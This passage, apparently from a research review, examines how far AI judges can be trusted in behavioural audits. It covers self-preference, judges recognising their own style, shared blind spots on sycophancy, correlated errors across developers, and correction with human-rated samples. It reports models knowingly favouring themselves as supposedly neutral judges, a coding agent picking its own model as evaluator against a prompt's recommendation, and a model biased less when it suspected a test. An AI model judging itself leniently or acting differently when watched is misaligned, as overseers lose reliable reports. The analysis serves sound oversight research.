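The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the four versions of the test. The versions differ in whether the prompt tells the grader that it is Claude and whether the grader may reason before it gives a score. Opus 4.7 showed more favouritism than the older Opus 4.6, so a good result for one judge doesn't guarantee a good result for its successor. The system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, lists no section on self-preference, although Ahlqvist and colleagues used Opus 5 as a judge.

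Even the largest of these effects is small, as Anthropic says, but it could still matter near a cut-off. If scores are whole numbers, an average shift of 0.4 could mean that the label moves two transcripts in five by one point. Suppose a judge flags transcripts that score 7 or more for sycophancy, and a fifth of the flagged transcripts score exactly 7. Two fifths of those would drop to 6, so the judge would flag 8% fewer transcripts. The average may also understate the effect on bad transcripts. If half the transcripts had no faults and got the same score under either label, an average shift of 0.2 overall would mean an average shift of 0.4 on the transcripts with faults.

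The judges Anthropic uses are not always the ones it tests. For a short additional audit in the Mythos 5 system card, the judge was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, but the label test covered the ordinary version. The difference may not matter, but the test doesn't show whether it does.

Bloom includes a set of tests in which the model being tested acts as the judge. Gupta and colleagues define self-preferential bias as knowingly choosing options that favour oneself when acting as a neutral judge. In a typical test, the model sees several equally good abstracts for a research paper, reads that it wrote one of them, and has to pick the best. Gupta and colleagues ran 300 tests on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored the results, and it had to know which model it was scoring to tell whether that model had chosen itself.

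The rate at which a model picks its own work needs a baseline, because even an unbiased model choosing among four equally good abstracts would pick its own a quarter of the time. The system card for Sonnet 4.5 accounts for this by reporting how much a model's choices change when an option is labelled with that model's name, whereas Bloom reports the share of conversations in which the model favoured itself. The two methods ranked four Claude models in a similar order.

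Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer reduced its bias, with the biggest drop between medium and high effort. The bias fell because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it spread its choices more evenly across the options. This reasoning only works if the model can tell which entry is its own, so it can't correct a preference for its own text when the text is unlabelled. Sonnet 4.5 also favoured itself less in conversations where it seemed to suspect a test. A grader that recognised Anthropic's label test could do the same, and the test would then understate its bias.

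*The Quiet Bundling* (2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, tested two coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3). Each agent graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, which the researchers credited at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude scored code about the same whether the label said Claude or Codex. Codex scored code slightly higher when the label said Codex. Both gave their highest scores to code labelled as human-written.

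The same agents behaved very differently when they had to choose a judge. The researchers described 30 situations that needed an evaluator, such as certifying an election or reviewing the safety of an AI system. When the agents were free to name any model, they almost always chose their own. Claude Code still did so in 92% of runs when the prompt recommended a competitor. Opus 4.6 without Claude Code's built-in instructions did so in only 7%, so most of the effect came from those instructions rather than the model. Someone who asks Claude Code to build an audit of Claude may therefore get a Claude judge without asking for one, and hiding names from that judge would not change how it was chosen.

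### Recognising a style

A judge may still recognise its own writing when the author's name is hidden. Panickssery and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of unlabelled news summaries, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model, and asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from those by people, but not from those by other models. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost always answered that it had not written it, even when it had.

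To test whether recognising their own text causes models to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. As recognition improved, the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in a straight line. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing lengths, fell along the same line.

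Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence, not proof, that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The training made the models more confident in general, which could have raised both measures because each is an average of the model's confidence. Suppose a model leans slightly towards its own summary on both questions, with a confidence of 0.55. If training makes it more decisive, both numbers could rise to 0.9 without either one causing the other. The experiment also had no independent ratings of the summaries' quality.

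A reader raised another doubt in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which summarises the paper. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself and compare the results. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the judge will approve its copy's answer more often, even without recognising who wrote it. Suppose a question has two defensible answers, and a model gives the first one 80% of the time. Two copies will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a different model that picks either answer half the time will agree with the judge only 50% of the time. The judge would appear to favour its own model by 18 percentage points, and hiding the author would not change that.

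Li and colleagues' judges, which favoured their own students without reliably recognising them, fit this second account better.

### Changing the words

Panickssery and colleagues had suggested testing this more directly by rewording a text so that its author is harder to recognise and seeing whether the preference falls. One of them later ran this test with a new co-author in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025). Five models answered reading-comprehension questions about long stories and articles, each choosing one of four options and giving a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's.

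Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. If a judge then chose its own wrong answer over a right one, the choice was a mistake regardless of taste, and they call this harmful self-preference. The larger models judged more accurately overall, but their accuracy fell further when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of pairs, though that answer was right in only 66%. Across the harmful cases, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63.

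They first had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the change, for 2,500 comparisons in all, and saw no difference in quality. The change made the judges worse at recognising their own answers and better at choosing the rival's right one. It affected a judge much more when the altered answer was its own than when it was grading two other models, so the synonyms had probably disguised the author and not spoiled the answer. These are the results for four judges that Mahbub and Feng added to the original five:

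| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer: before | After | Recognised its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The change helped modestly, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral's results also count against the idea that recognition drives the preference, because the model almost never identified its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answer over a right one in nearly three quarters of cases.

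Some of these votes reflect poor judgement rather than self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' control compares how often a judge votes for its own losing answers with how often it votes for another model's. They applied it to three of the original five judges. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own losing answers 25% to 53% of the time, depending on the rival, but only 6 to 8 percentage points more often than for another model's. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed no preference for their own answers with this control.

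Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. The judges became more likely to identify their own answers and to choose them when they were wrong, which suggests that style was not the only cause of the favouritism.

They explain this by what they call shared belief. With no difference in style left, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, whether it is asked which answer is better or which one it wrote. That seems right, but the method may also have contributed. A judge that thinks the rival is wrong might weaken the rival's argument while rewording it, even if it tries to keep the meaning. A third model with no answer of its own in the comparison would have less reason to do so.

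Mahbub and Feng also tested whether judges respond more to an explanation's style or to the answer it supports. They paired the rival's right answer with an explanation in the judge's own style, and the judge's wrong answer with the rival's explanation. The three larger models became more likely to choose the right answer, so for them style could outweigh the answer they had originally chosen. The two smaller models became more likely to choose their own wrong answers.

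Computer programs allow a stricter version of the experiment, because researchers can confirm that a rewritten program still does the same thing. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle programs and threw out the 2% whose output changed. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with GPT-4o's correct ones, it chose correctly 39% of the time before the restyling and 50% after. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37%. Judges differ in how much they depend on style, so rewording won't work for all of them.

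Rewording also makes judges less likely to choose their own answer when it is the right one. Across cases where the judge's own answer was right and cases where it was wrong, the synonyms raised accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the original five.

### A standard that judge and subject share

The questions in Mahbub and Feng's experiment had right answers, so a wrong belief shared by the judge and the model it graded could be identified as a mistake. Flattery has no answer key, so a judge can share the graded model's view without anyone noticing.

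Suppose a user tells an assistant they have cut off contact with their sister after one argument. The assistant replies that this took courage and that the user is finally putting themselves first, without asking what the argument was about. On a sycophancy scale from 1 to 10, five outside raters give the reply 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, an average of 6. The judge gives it a 2, because the judge and the assistant both learned in training that warm validation is a kindness.

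Now repeat the grading with different labels. For comparison, the table includes a judge that applies the outside raters' standard:

| What the judge reads above the reply | Judge with the raters' standard | Judge with the assistant's standard |
|---|---|---|
| "Written by Claude" | 6 | 2 |
| "Written by another developer's model" | 6 | 2 |
| No label | 6 | 2 |
| Name effect | 0 | 0 |

Both judges pass the label test perfectly, but the second one is 4 points too low every time. A little algebra shows why the test can't tell them apart. Write the judge's score as

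score = outside raters' score + name effect + style effect + standard effect

The label test subtracts a text's score under one label from its score under another. Because the text is the same, the raters' score, the style effect and the standard effect are also the same, so they cancel and leave only the difference between the two name effects. The result would be the same whether the standard effect was 0, −4 or −8. With more transcripts, the test would measure the difference in name effects more precisely, but it still couldn't measure the standard effect.

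A null result on the label test is evidence against bias from knowing who wrote an answer, but it doesn't test for bias from training that the judge shares with the model it grades. The same limit applies to the self-preference test on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic cites in defence of its constitution scores.

The choice of faults also limits the label test. Most people would call it wrong for an agent to give itself extra permissions or mislead a user, and developers work hard to train out such behaviour, so these are the faults on which a judge is least likely to share a blind spot with the subject. Anthropic could instead relabel transcripts full of mild, undeserved praise, but the test would still measure only the effect of the name. Detecting a standard that the judge and the subject share requires comparing the judge's score with someone else's.

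### Measuring the three effects separately

To estimate how much each effect contributes, an evaluator can combine label swaps, paraphrasing and outside raters in one experiment. All three have to use the same transcripts, because otherwise a difference between transcripts could be mistaken for a difference between judges.

The evaluator first removes every mention of the author from the transcripts, including the file's label, any line where the assistant introduces itself as Claude, and any use of its name in the opening instructions. A model from neither the judge's family nor the subject's then rewords the assistant's replies, keeping the content and the amount of praise. The judge scores each version under a Claude label, under another developer's label and with no label, in separate sessions so that it can't compare them. Outside raters also score both versions without labels, with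 different raters for each version.

Here is what the average sycophancy scores might look like for a judge with all three problems:

| | Original wording | Reworded by a third model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, labelled as Claude's | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Judge, labelled as another developer's | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Judge, no label | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Outside raters, no label | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The Claude label lowers the judge's score by 0.6 compared with the other label, in both columns. That is the name effect.

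Comparing the two columns gives the style effect. Rewording raises the judge's unlabelled sycophancy score by 1.0 but lowers the raters' score by 0.2, perhaps because it toned down a compliment. If rewording had affected the judge's score as it did the raters', the judge's score would also have fallen by 0.2, so the familiar wording had lowered it by 1.2 points.

In this example, blinding alone would raise the judge's score on the original text from 1.7 to 2.0, still 4.0 points below the raters' score. Removing the style as well would narrow the gap to 2.8 points, with the judge at 3.0 and the raters at 5.8. Style therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 4.0 points that remain after blinding.

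Some of the 2.8 points may come from the judge being lenient about everything, rather than from a shared standard. The evaluator can check this by adding transcripts with a fault unrelated to praise, such as an assistant claiming it ran a test when it didn't. If the judge also scores those below the raters, by 0.5 points, about 2.3 points are specific to flattery. Transcripts from an unrelated model, such as GPT, provide a similar check. If rewording GPT's replies raises the judge's scores as much as rewording Claude's does, the judge is reacting to the paraphrase and not to Claude's style.

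Paraphrasing is the hardest step to do well. Synonyms don't change whether a reading-comprehension answer is right, but they can change how sycophantic a reply is. Replacing "remarkable" with "good" may disguise the author, but it also weakens the praise, so raters have to score both versions. If their average score drops by 2 points after the rewording, the paraphrase has removed the fault being graded, and the evaluator should discard it and try again. Long transcripts are even harder to paraphrase, because the commands an agent ran and the files it read must stay exactly the same.

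The experiment also can't show whether the remaining 2.3 points reflect a standard peculiar to Claude or one that most developers' models have learned. Testing this would require judge models from other developers to grade the same transcripts. If they also score well below the raters, replacing the Claude judge with one of them would not bring the verdict much closer to the raters'.

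## How independent are judges from different developers?

People who build panels of judges from different companies, such as GPT and Claude, assume that the models make mistakes on different transcripts, so one can catch a fault that another misses. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on tasks with known answers or human labels, where they can count errors. They have found that the best models share many of their errors, even when different companies made them.

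### Do judges approve mistakes they would make themselves?

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a similarity measure called CAPA. Its formula is the same as kappa's, but kappa works out chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict, while CAPA works it out from the models' accuracy. For questions with *k* options and two models that are right with probabilities *a* and *b*,

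chance agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1)

Two models that are each right on 80% of five-option questions have a chance agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. If the models give the same answer 79% of the time, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.40. Independent models would score 0. Goel and colleagues also use the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top answer, so two models that split their probability between the same options aren't treated as disagreeing completely when their top answers differ.

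Goel and colleagues then put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. On average, a judge's marks had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to that judge. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble a good judge and deserve good marks. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen had been right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

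A judge without an answer key approves a wrong answer if it holds the same mistaken belief, even if it has no favourites and comes from a different developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed this directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using each judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer wrong. A judge that would have praised the ice-delivery plan may approve another model's praise in the same way, though neither team tested flattery.

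### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

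On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by another 7.6. Accuracy mattered less, adding about 5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, which includes many closed commercial models, accuracy added 13.5 points and a common developer only 2.2. Models from different companies may also be related in ways that aren't public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

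Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, replacing an old outside judge with a better one could make the panel less diverse.

Agreement on wrong answers isn't proof of shared training, since some wrong options tempt everyone. Kuai and colleagues, whose audit of 18 models allowed for the difficulty of the questions, dealt with this problem too. Their first index averages the following quantity over all questions:

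easiness × (joint failure − *p* × *q*)

Joint failure is 1 if both models got the question wrong and 0 otherwise. Easiness is the share of the other 16 models that got it right, and *p* and *q* are the two models' expected failure rates at that level of difficulty. If both models fail a question that 90% of the others got right, and each had a 10% chance of failing it, the question contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89. A joint failure on a question that 90% of the others got wrong contributes only about 0.02. The second index measures how much more often two failing models choose the same wrong option than that option's popularity with the other models predicts.

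The audit found significant dependence within the Llama family, but also among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kuai and colleagues then used three of the models as judges on different subjects. The stronger the dependence between a judge and the model it graded, the less reliable the judge's approval was, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two indices. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.46 on mathematics problems.

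Those correlations may overstate the role of dependence. Kuai and colleagues measured reliability as the share of approved answers that were correct. This share is lower for a weak model even if the judge is equally lenient to every model, because a weak model gives the judge more wrong answers to approve. Their remedy, which gives less weight to dependent judges, raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, only slightly more than the 88.1% reached by weighting the judges by accuracy alone.

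### The effective number of judges

The cost of shared errors to a panel follows from a short calculation. Suppose *n* judges make errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at *r* on average. The error of the panel's average score then has a variance of

σ² / *n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *m* fully independent judges, it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as precise as the panel:

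effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation *r* between each pair of judges' errors is 0.6, five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 judges with independent errors, or 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6). Twenty such judges are equivalent to about 1.6, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.67.

Even this is optimistic for an audit, because a correlation doesn't measure errors that are the same on every transcript. If every judge always scored sycophancy 2 points too low, the panel's average would be 2 points too low even if *r* were 0 and the effective number of judges were 5.

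Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label was taken as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

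Larger panels do little better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same kind of data and got an effective number of 1.97 to 2.23 from 32 judges. They also showed that the number depends on the panel's purpose. When they compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread of people's answers, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. An effective number from one task therefore shouldn't be applied to another, especially when the tasks differ as much as judging sentence logic and judging flattery.

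### Why agreement overstates accuracy

Suppose five judges each classify transcripts as sycophantic or not with 80% accuracy. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6 if all five share a single verdict on a random 60% of the transcripts and judge the rest independently, with 80% accuracy on both sets.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts on which all five agree | 33% | 73% |
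| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 99.9% | 84% |

The correlated panel agrees more than twice as often as the independent one, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Someone who saw only the verdicts would probably trust the correlated panel more. In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

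Correlated errors can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by giving five small open models two prompts each, and had them compare pairs of answers. In up to 28% of samples of 100 pairs, the difference was statistically significant when they counted each judge's vote as a separate observation but not when they counted each pair once. An auditor who has ten judges grade 100 transcripts therefore still has only 100 observations.

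The correlation between two judges' scores can't stand in for *r*. Judges' scores also correlate because both track real differences between transcripts. If a score is the right score plus an error, then

score correlation = (variance of right scores + *r* × variance of errors) / (variance of right scores + variance of errors)

If the right scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, two judges' scores correlate at 0.80 when *r* is 0 and at 0.92 when *r* is 0.6. If the transcripts are so alike that the right scores have a variance of only 0.25, those correlations fall to 0.20 and 0.68. Independent judges can therefore have more strongly correlated scores than dependent judges do on a different set of transcripts. For this reason, nobody can calculate an effective number from the correlations between Petri's judges, or between Anthropic's graders of even-handedness, without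 the right scores or human ratings as an estimate of them.

### The newest judges

Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known, the three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to behavioural auditing, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation between their errors was 0.60.

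Because such accurate judges make few errors, faulty labels can distort the estimate. Suppose each judge is actually wrong on 4% of the pairs, independently of the others, and 4% of the labels are wrong. The judges would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46, entirely because of the bad labels. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels changed little, but they tested this with the small open models, which were wrong far more often. Wrong labels could explain less of the result on the safety pairs, where the judges disagreed with the labels 29% of the time.

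Six leading models had an effective number of 1.88, and adding five small ones raised it to 3.83. Yet the majority vote of the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel of bad judges can still have a high one. Judges that flipped coins, for example, would make independent errors.

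The most detailed evidence on rubric scoring comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper compares fast, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Each model applied the same criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had rated. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings. For chatbot replies, their agreement averaged 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with people, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. For learners' essays, the figures were 0.38 and 0.18.

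Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets. Despite Jev's unusual design, the three other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

Noisy human labels could produce part of this pattern. Among texts rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. But noise doesn't explain the essay results, since people agreed with each other at 0.50 on the essays. People put 36% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. The judges shared a harsher standard than the human raters, which could not be seen from the judges' agreement with each other.

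### Does a different company help at all?

If a company's own data and methods caused most errors, judges from one company would share far more errors than judges from different companies. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs all crossed company lines, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.
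- Hossain and colleagues found 0.40 among three Gemini judges and 0.42 between leading models from different companies.
- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge erred more alike than two Qwen judges of different sizes, though it tested very few models.
- *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, found 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges counted as about 2.6, but the panel still beat every single judge in it.

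The gap in *SynthAVE* may be larger because some of its judges seem to be the same model with a different prompt. If the aim is to find judges that make different errors, choosing one from another company is a reasonable start, but measuring the errors is much more reliable.

### Where the shared errors might come from

Ambiguous items are the least troubling explanation for the judges' shared errors, because the judges may not be wrong on those items. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing answers from the hundred human labels on each item. These panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, which implies that ambiguity alone produces an average error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The models' errors correlated at 0.33 to 0.39 on the same data, so ambiguity accounts for only part of the overlap. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges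 were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. An auditor could check for ambiguity by having new people rate the transcripts on which every judge disagreed with the first raters.

Another possibility is that the rubric leaves out something the human raters knew. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the judges' instructions to untrained people. If those people make the same errors as the judges, the written criteria are at fault; otherwise, the models' training is the more likely cause.

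Developers train on much of the same web text, which may teach every model the same mistaken beliefs. Researchers could test this by comparing models before and after post-training, since errors that models already share after pretraining can't come from human raters or safety training. Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that preference training slightly lowered the correlation between the errors of three small models. They used only about 200 examples, however, so their result is weak evidence about the far longer training of commercial models.

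Training on another developer's outputs could pass on its models' errors, just as it passes on the preferences behind preference leakage. Researchers could test this by training copies of one open model on answers from different companies' models and checking whose errors each copy picks up. A similar experiment could test whether judges share errors because companies give their raters similar guidelines. Researchers would train two copies on the same replies, but the raters for each copy would have different instructions about praise. If similar guidelines cause the shared errors, the two copies should misjudge different transcripts.

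### What a second developer's judge can show

Supporters of mixed panels can reply that partial independence is enough for their main purpose, which is to expose a bias peculiar to one developer. This is a good reply. Write each judge's error as

error = part common to all judges + part peculiar to its developer

If the two parts are unrelated and the judges' errors are equally large, *r* is the common part's share of the variance. An *r* of 0.56 therefore leaves 44% of the variance specific to each developer. When two judges score the same transcript, subtracting one score from the other removes the common part. This is why Awuni and colleagues could measure family preference by changing the judge, and why errors that all their judges shared don't undermine the result.

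Averaging two judges' scores is much less effective than subtracting one from the other. Suppose careful readers give the ice-delivery transcript a 7 for sycophancy. All judges score such praise 2 points too low, and Claude takes off another point because of its own training, so Claude gives the transcript a 4 and GPT gives it a 5. The difference between their scores equals Claude's extra point, but the average is 4.5, far below the 7 needed to flag the transcript.

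A second developer's judge can thus support some conclusions and not others:

| Result | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The judges differ on Claude's transcripts but not on other models' | At least one judge treats Claude's behaviour differently | Which judge is closer to careful readers |
| The judges differ by the same amount on every model's transcripts | One judge is harsher in general | Which level of harshness is right |
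| The judges agree | Neither has a large bias that the other lacks | Whether both are wrong |

An auditor can follow up disagreements by reading the transcripts on which the judges differ, but errors the judges share are harder to find. If Claude, GPT and Gemini all gave the ice-delivery transcript a 4 when it deserved a 7, a judge from a fourth company would probably give it a 4 too, and nobody would discover the error until a person read the transcript.

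## How much a small set of human ratings can correct

People have to read transcripts to find an error that every model judge shares, but perhaps only a small number of transcripts. In a common compromise, a model judge scores every transcript and people rate a random sample, called the anchor set. The auditor uses the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings on that sample to estimate the judge's error and correct its result for the whole audit.

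Survey statisticians have long used this idea, which they call a difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system and to quantities more complicated than an average. For a simple rate, the method is

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unrated transcripts + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

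Suppose an audit for sycophancy produces 2,200 transcripts and people rate a random 200 of them. The judge flags 12% of the other 2,000. On the 200, the verdicts are:

| | People flag | People don't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 18 (9%) | 4 (2%) | 22 (11%) |
| Judge doesn't flag | 18 (9%) | 160 (80%) | 178 (89%) |
| Total | 36 (18%) | 164 (82%) | 200 |

People flag 7 points more than the judge does, so the corrected rate is 12% + 7% = 19%.

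The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, comes from both sets of transcripts:

standard error = √(variance of (human − judge) / *n* + variance of the judge's flags / *N*)

*n* is the number of rated transcripts (200) and *N* is the number of others (2,000). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the first variance for any yes-or-no judge as the share of misses plus the share of false alarms, minus the square of the judge's bias. In the example, this is 0.09 + 0.02 − 0.07² = 0.105. The second variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106, so the standard error is √(0.105/200 + 0.106/2,000), or 2.4 percentage points.

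| Estimate | Rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | 0.7 points | 10.6% to 13.4% |
| People alone | 18% | 2.7 points | 12.7% to 23.3% |
| Corrected judge | 19% | 2.4 points | 14.3% to 23.7% |

The judge's scores alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. Correcting them with the human ratings fixes this, though the result is only a little more precise than using the human ratings alone. Without the judge, people would have had to rate about 255 transcripts to reach the same precision of 2.4 points, so using the judge saved about 55 ratings.

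The judge saves so few human ratings because it contributes only a small adjustment to the people's own rate. The corrected rate can be rewritten as 18% + (12% − 11%), where 18% is the people's rate and the difference in brackets adjusts for a sample that happened to contain slightly fewer suspicious transcripts than the rest of the audit. Having the judge score 200,000 more transcripts instead of 2,000 would lower the standard error only from 2.4 points to 2.3.

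A bad judge can make the estimate worse than one based on human ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight estimated from the data. The weight is close to 0 for a judge that guesses and close to 1 for an accurate one. In the example it is about 0.65, which gives a rate of 18.7% with a standard error of 2.3 points, about the same as 290 human ratings would give without the judge.

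### How many ratings a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far any such correction can go. Even with unlimited scores from the judge, the number of human ratings is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. They proved that for yes-or-no verdicts on random samples, no other unbiased method can beat the weighted correction. When judge and people flag equally often, ρ is the same number as kappa.

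| Correlation with people | What 200 human ratings are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 267 |
| 0.58 (the example above) | 303 |
| 0.70 | 392 |
| 0.80 | 556 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 |

Their best-known result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. It assumes that the judge's verdicts match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model gets its task right. Then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the correction can at best halve the number of human ratings needed. Under these assumptions, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is checking, which makes the model's faults hard to detect.

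Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on real benchmarks. The saving stayed below a factor of two for all six models in MT-Bench when GPT-4 was the judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are very old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models one uses.

A judge with a high agreement rate is still subject to the limit. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with people on 92% of verdicts, its estimate of a model's score can still be wrong by up to 8 points in either direction. That agreement rate alone guarantees that the judge ranks two models correctly only if their scores differ by more than 16 points.

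Whether the limit applies to flattery and deception depends on how common the fault is. The mathematics still applies, since Dorner and colleagues include safety tests in which a reply counts as correct if it is safe. But while the assumption means on an exam that the judge knows no more than the model being tested, in an audit it means that the judge disagrees with people on at least as many transcripts as contain the fault.

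In the sycophancy example, the judge disagrees with people on 11% of transcripts, fewer than the 18% that contain the fault, so the halving limit doesn't apply. A looser limit applies instead, under which the factor can't exceed 2/ε if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the subject. Here that is 2 / 0.61 = 3.3, but the actual factor is only 1.5. For a fault in 1% of transcripts, the halving limit applies unless the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 1%. People seldom agree that well with each other, so I expect the halving limit to hold for most rare faults.

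Judges can do better than that on common faults with a clear rubric. In Bentley and colleagues' suicide-risk study, the judges' alphas were 0.77 to 0.82. If we treat these roughly as correlations, 200 clinician ratings would be worth up to about 490 to 610. For political lean, where model judges and volunteers correlated at 0.626, 200 ratings would be worth at most about 330.

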